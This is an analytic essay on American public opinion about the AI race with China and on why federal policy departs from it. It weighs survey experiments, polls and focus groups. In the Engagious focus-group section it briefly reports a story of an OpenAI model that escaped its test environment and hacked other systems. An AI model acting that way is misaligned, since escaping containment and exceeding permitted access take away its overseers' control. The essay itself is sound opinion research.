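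Chinese leaders have reasons to watch public opinion, especially where it might lead to unrest. Mass unemployment caused by AI could put more pressure on them than public views about the United States would. But premises 2 and 5 of the arms-race argument are about how the Chinese government and Chinese companies behave, so they must be tested against evidence on budgets, laboratories, chips and negotiations.

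## How firm these opinions are and why policy has not followed them

Public opinion threatens American politicians only if people hold it firmly, which can mean three separate things. People may keep an opinion after hearing a good case for the other side. They may keep it even when the politicians they support disagree. The opinion may also be salient, meaning that it influences how they vote, donate or write to Congress. A voter might still want strict AI rules after hearing every argument about China, yet choose her senator based on grocery prices.

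### What Americans did with arms-race messages in 2018

The most complete experiment on the arms-race argument dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A randomly chosen quarter read nothing more and formed the control group. Each of the others also read one of these messages:

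- The nationalist message reported that military and technology leaders wanted far more spending on AI to keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who thought China had the basic components for winning.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush out military AI they could not understand or control, and that a fast, automated escalation could involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
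- The common-humanity message repeated the warning about accidents word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also thought that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table leaves out people who were neutral or had no opinion.

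| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

No message changed agreement with either statement by more than about three points. With roughly 500 people in each group, a difference of less than six points in agreement could easily be chance. But the war-risk message raised disagreement with military investment by six points, which is harder to attribute to chance because few people disagreed to begin with.

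Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risk message decreased agreement by 27%, which is probably the relative fall in the average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points. Among people who gave an opinion, the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the group given the message. That is a drop of roughly 30%, but only a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points.

Even this effect may be due to chance. Each of the three messages was compared with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The common-humanity message also casts doubt on the effect, because it contained the same warning about accidents but did not change support for investment. But Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or Hawking's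 hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning.

Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain the policy trade-offs, because most respondents did not treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. In their survey, also published by GovAI, answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was slightly more negative among people who read the war-risk message (−0.12) than in the control group (−0.06), according to *Appendix C*, and only the war-risk group clearly preferred cooperation to investment. Zhang and Dafoe therefore suggest testing opinion articles or videos which explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. They also report that just 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, because the figure would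 be close to half if the answers were unrelated.

Their advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, since none of the messages explained how one policy could undermine the other. Both statements did mention a downside, and about half of respondents accepted each anyway. Later polls suggest that spelling out a trade-off can change people's answers, though not always in favor of restraint.

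The failure of the nationalist message does not show that Americans' views were already firm in 2018, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measured the effect of adding a second paragraph to the race story, not the effect of the story itself.

### A larger shift, measured with a weaker method

America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift after respondents considered the threat from China. Support for rapid AI development rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, about a quarter of those who had wanted limits stopped supporting them.

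A before-and-after question is weaker evidence than random assignment because the same people answer twice, with no comparison group. Some respondents may change their answer because they guess that the pollster expects it, which exaggerates the effect of the threat. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which hides the effect. The totals don't show which was more common. In a randomised version, half the sample would read about China and everyone would answer once, so the two halves would differ only by chance and by what they had read.

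The survey also gave respondents only one side of the argument between the two questions. It did not then remind them of the dangers of speed and ask a third time, which might have led some to return to their first answer. Like the 2018 experiment, it predates today's AI systems and is better read as a record of past opinion than as a measure of current opinion.

### Newer tests

Randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 address questions related to the arms-race argument but do not test it. In Diffusion's British experiment, mentioning China barely changed how important people thought a national AI industry was, but the question did not mention slowing AI down. In a pilot reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, and varied who owned it. Support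 for advanced technology was lower when a competitor country owned it (2.6) than when it was American (3.5). This is a preference about which products to use, and someone who wants to keep out Chinese AI could also want American AI to go slowly.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a smaller pilot, with 42 participants, that examined how a story about an AI-driven conflict affects people's forecasts. The average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree on a robust pause rose from 13% to 19%. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, and expecting a pause is different from wanting one. Still, it suggests that fear of conflict need not make agreements seem less likely.

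*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested the persuasive language of real advocates in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Respondents saw quotations in random order without the speakers' names. One came from David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who wanted the government to do everything it could "to help our companies win" and to remove red tape. Thirty-five percent agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of this view, but more respondents agreed with it than disagreed. It was less popular than a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment, which 60% accepted.

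Focus groups show how people reason when they hear both arguments at length. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. That worry is premise 5 of the arms-race argument, but most of these men saw it as a reason to bind both countries and supported a binding international agreement.

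The same tests found that people do change their minds about the danger of AI. In the first round, warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Participants in the first round had backed the specific safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. A script promising miracles from AI persuaded few liberals or conservatives. Engagious did not assign participants to scripts at random and changed more than one thing between the rounds, so the tests are useful for finding persuasive arguments but do not reliably measure their effects.

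### Whether Republicans follow Trump on China

Trump publicly refused a slowdown on 13 September 2026. If Republican voters take their opinions from him, they should have become less willing since then to risk a Chinese lead for the sake of safety, and the gap between them and Democrats should have grown.

A partisan gap over AI in general had already opened by then. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question and found that 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats were more concerned. Opinions of AI companies diverged further. According to Axios Harris data described by The Washington Times (2026), the two parties viewed the companies about equally in 2024, but Republicans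 then warmed to them and Democrats turned sharply against them. Trump's return to office and the companies' new closeness to him could both be causes. That closeness gave Democrats a reason to dislike the companies that had nothing to do with China.

Voters in both parties have also heard about the rivalry with China from their own leaders. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that Joe Biden emphasised keeping AI away from adversaries like China, while Trump has declared that the country is in a race for "global dominance". A Democrat who trusted Biden could come to see China as a dangerous rival without concluding that AI companies need fewer rules.

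The best evidence on Republicans just after Trump's refusal comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an opt-in poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety first on AI and 18% put innovation first, not far from the 80% and 10% among Democrats. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure.

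Many Republicans did not know Trump's position. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% were not sure. The poll therefore does not prove that the 73% of Republicans who put safety first would still do so if they knew his position. At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first. However, the question did not mention China, and Trump's voters leaned towards keeping the lead in that month's Politico poll, which did.

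Republican voters have been more independent of their leaders in the dispute over state AI laws. Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders tried twice to add a ban on state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass, and that Trump signed an executive order on the subject after both attempts failed. Even after months of this pressure, only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

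Differences between the parties also depend on the wording. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute finding that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review of advanced models before release. On another of the institute's questions about formal review, support was 66% among Republicans and 64% among Democrats. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to favour government testing for national security (65% to 56%). A reporter could use one of these results to show that the parties are splitting and another to show that they agree.

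To find out whether voters have moved apart on China since September, a pollster would have to repeat an identical trade-off question from before Trump's refusal and compare the changes in each party:

growth of the gap = (Democrats after − Democrats before) − (Republicans after − Republicans before)

Suppose that support for strict rules at the risk of a Chinese lead fell from 70% to 68% among Democrats and from 50% to 42% among Republicans. The gap between the parties would have grown by 6 points, from 20 to 26. Ordinary polls are too small to detect that change. With 340 members of each party in each survey, the margin of error for the growth is about 11 points even before weighting, and cutting it to five points would take about 1,540 members of each party per survey. Interviewing the same people both times would help. It would also solve the problem that people who dislike Trump's policies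 may stop calling themselves Republicans, leaving a more loyal group behind.

Even a clear change would not prove that Trump caused it, because Republicans were hearing about cyberattacks and summits in the same weeks. To isolate his influence, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that he opposes a slowdown because of China, then ask everyone about the trade-off. None of the polls described here did either of these things, so a widening on the China question is plausible but unproven.

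AI policy could still become reliably partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study based on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, identifies four possible triggers, including disagreement over what the problem is and over which policy tools to use. If Democrats come to see AI as a problem of corporate power and Republicans come to see it as a contest with China, they may disagree about rules even when they fear the same accidents.

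### How much AI weighs in an election

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (29 September 2026) reports that 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This figure does not measure how many voters would reject a candidate they otherwise liked because of that candidate's position on AI.

The same Quinnipiac poll also asked which party would do a better job on seven issues, and the answers suggest that many people have not thought about AI in party terms. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats, 29% chose the Republicans and 16% gave no opinion. On each of the other six issues, including health care, immigration and corruption, at most 6% gave no opinion. Two weeks earlier, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which the Republicans had a small advantage on AI. The two polls were close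 together but favored opposite parties, so these opinions are probably weak, although the pollsters may also have worded the question differently.

Ratings of importance are a poor guide to salience, because people can rate everything as important. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of thirteen AI problems very important. Questions that compare AI with other issues are more informative. Toscano and Stone asked parents who were registered voters what worried them about their children's future, and 38% mentioned AI's effect on the children's job prospects. The same share mentioned the country's political direction, while more mentioned health (51%), crime (50%) and education (47%), and fewer mentioned climate change (21%). Because the question was about children's futures and the AI concern was about jobs, the ranking does not show how much a treaty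 or the race with China would matter to respondents.

People who expect AI to become a big issue may not yet treat it as one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% thought it would become more important politically. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about human extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and cannot connect the danger to anything in their own lives. This fits the Engagious groups, where a real incident worked after general warnings had failed. A treaty with China is at least as remote from daily life as extinction, so it may be even harder to turn into a voting issue.

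Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes directly. They asked each respondent about a candidate for Congress in 2026, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on the other two positions, but Republican-leaning voters in the six states that the survey sampled more heavily reacted against them. The think tank put the result more strongly in the summary of *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, which calls fast AI development a political loser for Republicans.

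Random assignment makes the comparison between positions valid, but Toscano and Stone acknowledge that the size of any swing is uncertain. Respondents knew only two things about the candidate, so AI was bound to matter. In a real race they would also know the candidate's record and positions on taxes and abortion. Protecting children is also the most sympathetic case for regulation. A candidate who promised safety at the risk of a Chinese lead might do much worse.

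A small bloc of committed voters can still matter. If 3% of the electorate chose a candidate mainly on AI, and four in five of them wanted stricter rules, a candidate who supported such rules would gain 0.03 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.8 points, over an opponent who did not. That would be enough to decide a close election but not to change the result in a safe seat. The 3% is invented, and the real share could be several times higher or close to zero, since either is consistent with a 71% preference.

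### Why policy differs from opinion

Policy is clearly out of line with public opinion on domestic AI guardrails, which large majorities want but the federal government has mostly left to companies. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar mismatch in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with its own interest in restraining AI. A government that refuses to risk a Chinese lead, or to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, is not obviously defying the public, so the gap to explain is mainly the absence of binding rules at home.

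Low salience is the simplest explanation. A politician who ignores 71% of voters loses little if most of them vote on other issues. Low salience is also consistent with the high share of people who have no opinion about which party is better on AI. It makes inaction politically safer, but it does not explain why leaders would prefer inaction.

Industry influence may help explain why policy has not followed public opinion. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues that companies use the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules. Costigan, in *Why Do We Need AGI?*, describes television-style advertising by the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, that presented China as a threat to American innovation. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret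 that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

These accounts establish that companies make the argument and pay to spread it. They are weaker evidence that the argument changed any decision, because some officials would fear China without any lobbying. The industry also lost both attempts in Congress to block state laws. Those defeats show the limits of its influence, but they may also show that opponents of the ban had the easier task, since it is easier to stop a bill than to pass one. That advantage usually belongs to the companies, which can get what they want if Congress does nothing. Federal guardrails need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate.

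A more charitable explanation is that leaders know things voters don't. Presidents see intelligence on Chinese laboratories and weapons, and if it is alarming enough, they may be right to disregard the polls. If information were the main cause of the gap, though, better-informed citizens should be closer to their leaders. Lundgren and Tallberg found the reverse in their seven countries, where people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Knowing about AI is different from knowing what the Chinese army plans, but when Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents an alarming extract from a leaked official memo, it made them no keener on military investment. Leaders' information can also be more biased than the public's, because much of it comes from companies and officials who gain from a race.

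Distrust of both parties may also help explain why policy has not followed opinion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 26% of voters approved of the Republicans in Congress and 22% of the Democrats. Voters who want guardrails may not believe that either party would deliver them, and so have no reason to switch votes. In the Engagious groups, conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted the bureaucracy, and some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since unpopular parties still pass laws on subjects that voters care about.

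The low priority voters give AI probably matters most, because it lets leaders hold back for any of the other reasons without losing many votes. If so, an incident that makes AI a voting issue could change domestic policy quickly. It would do less for international rules because, as Abiri argues, the race mindset is also an obstacle to them. Each power hesitates to accept limits that might restrain it more than its rival, and American voters cannot influence how Beijing judges that risk.

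### Whether governments should follow these opinions at all

Some people would consider the gap between public opinion and policy a good thing. They would argue that most voters have never read a treaty, don't know how many chips China has, and form an opinion in the seconds they take to answer a poll question. In their view, it would be reckless for a government to base its strategy towards a nuclear-armed rival on such answers, especially when the answers change with the wording of the question.

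The objection is strongest on the arms-race argument's factual claims. Majority opinion cannot settle whether China is close behind (premise 2), whether adopting rules would mean losing the lead (premise 3) or whether inspectors could catch cheating (part of premise 5), because these questions depend on evidence. The objection is weaker on premise 4, that losing the lead is worse than the dangers of moving fast. Experts can try to estimate how likely each outcome is, but expertise in computing or intelligence gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe other people should bear in exchange for national power.

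Defenders of the experts can answer that judgements of fact and value are hard to separate. If a voter would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe but not a 10% risk, and she misjudges which she faces, her vote will not serve her own values. This is a good argument for informing people before asking their opinion. When the Program for Public Consultation did so, majorities still favoured all five domestic proposals it tested. Steven Kull, its director, concluded that Americans are wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

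Leaders who reject public opinion because it is uninformed could commission the same kind of exercise on the China question. Experts on both sides would agree on a range for the chance that a slowdown loses the West its lead, and another for the chance that it prevents a disaster. Citizens would then choose whether to slow down under several assumptions within those ranges. If most chose to slow down even under the assumptions least favourable to doing so, ignorance would no longer be a good reason to overrule them. If their choice changed with the assumptions, the dispute would depend on which assumptions are correct, and leaders who rely on secret information would have to explain why the public should trust their estimate.
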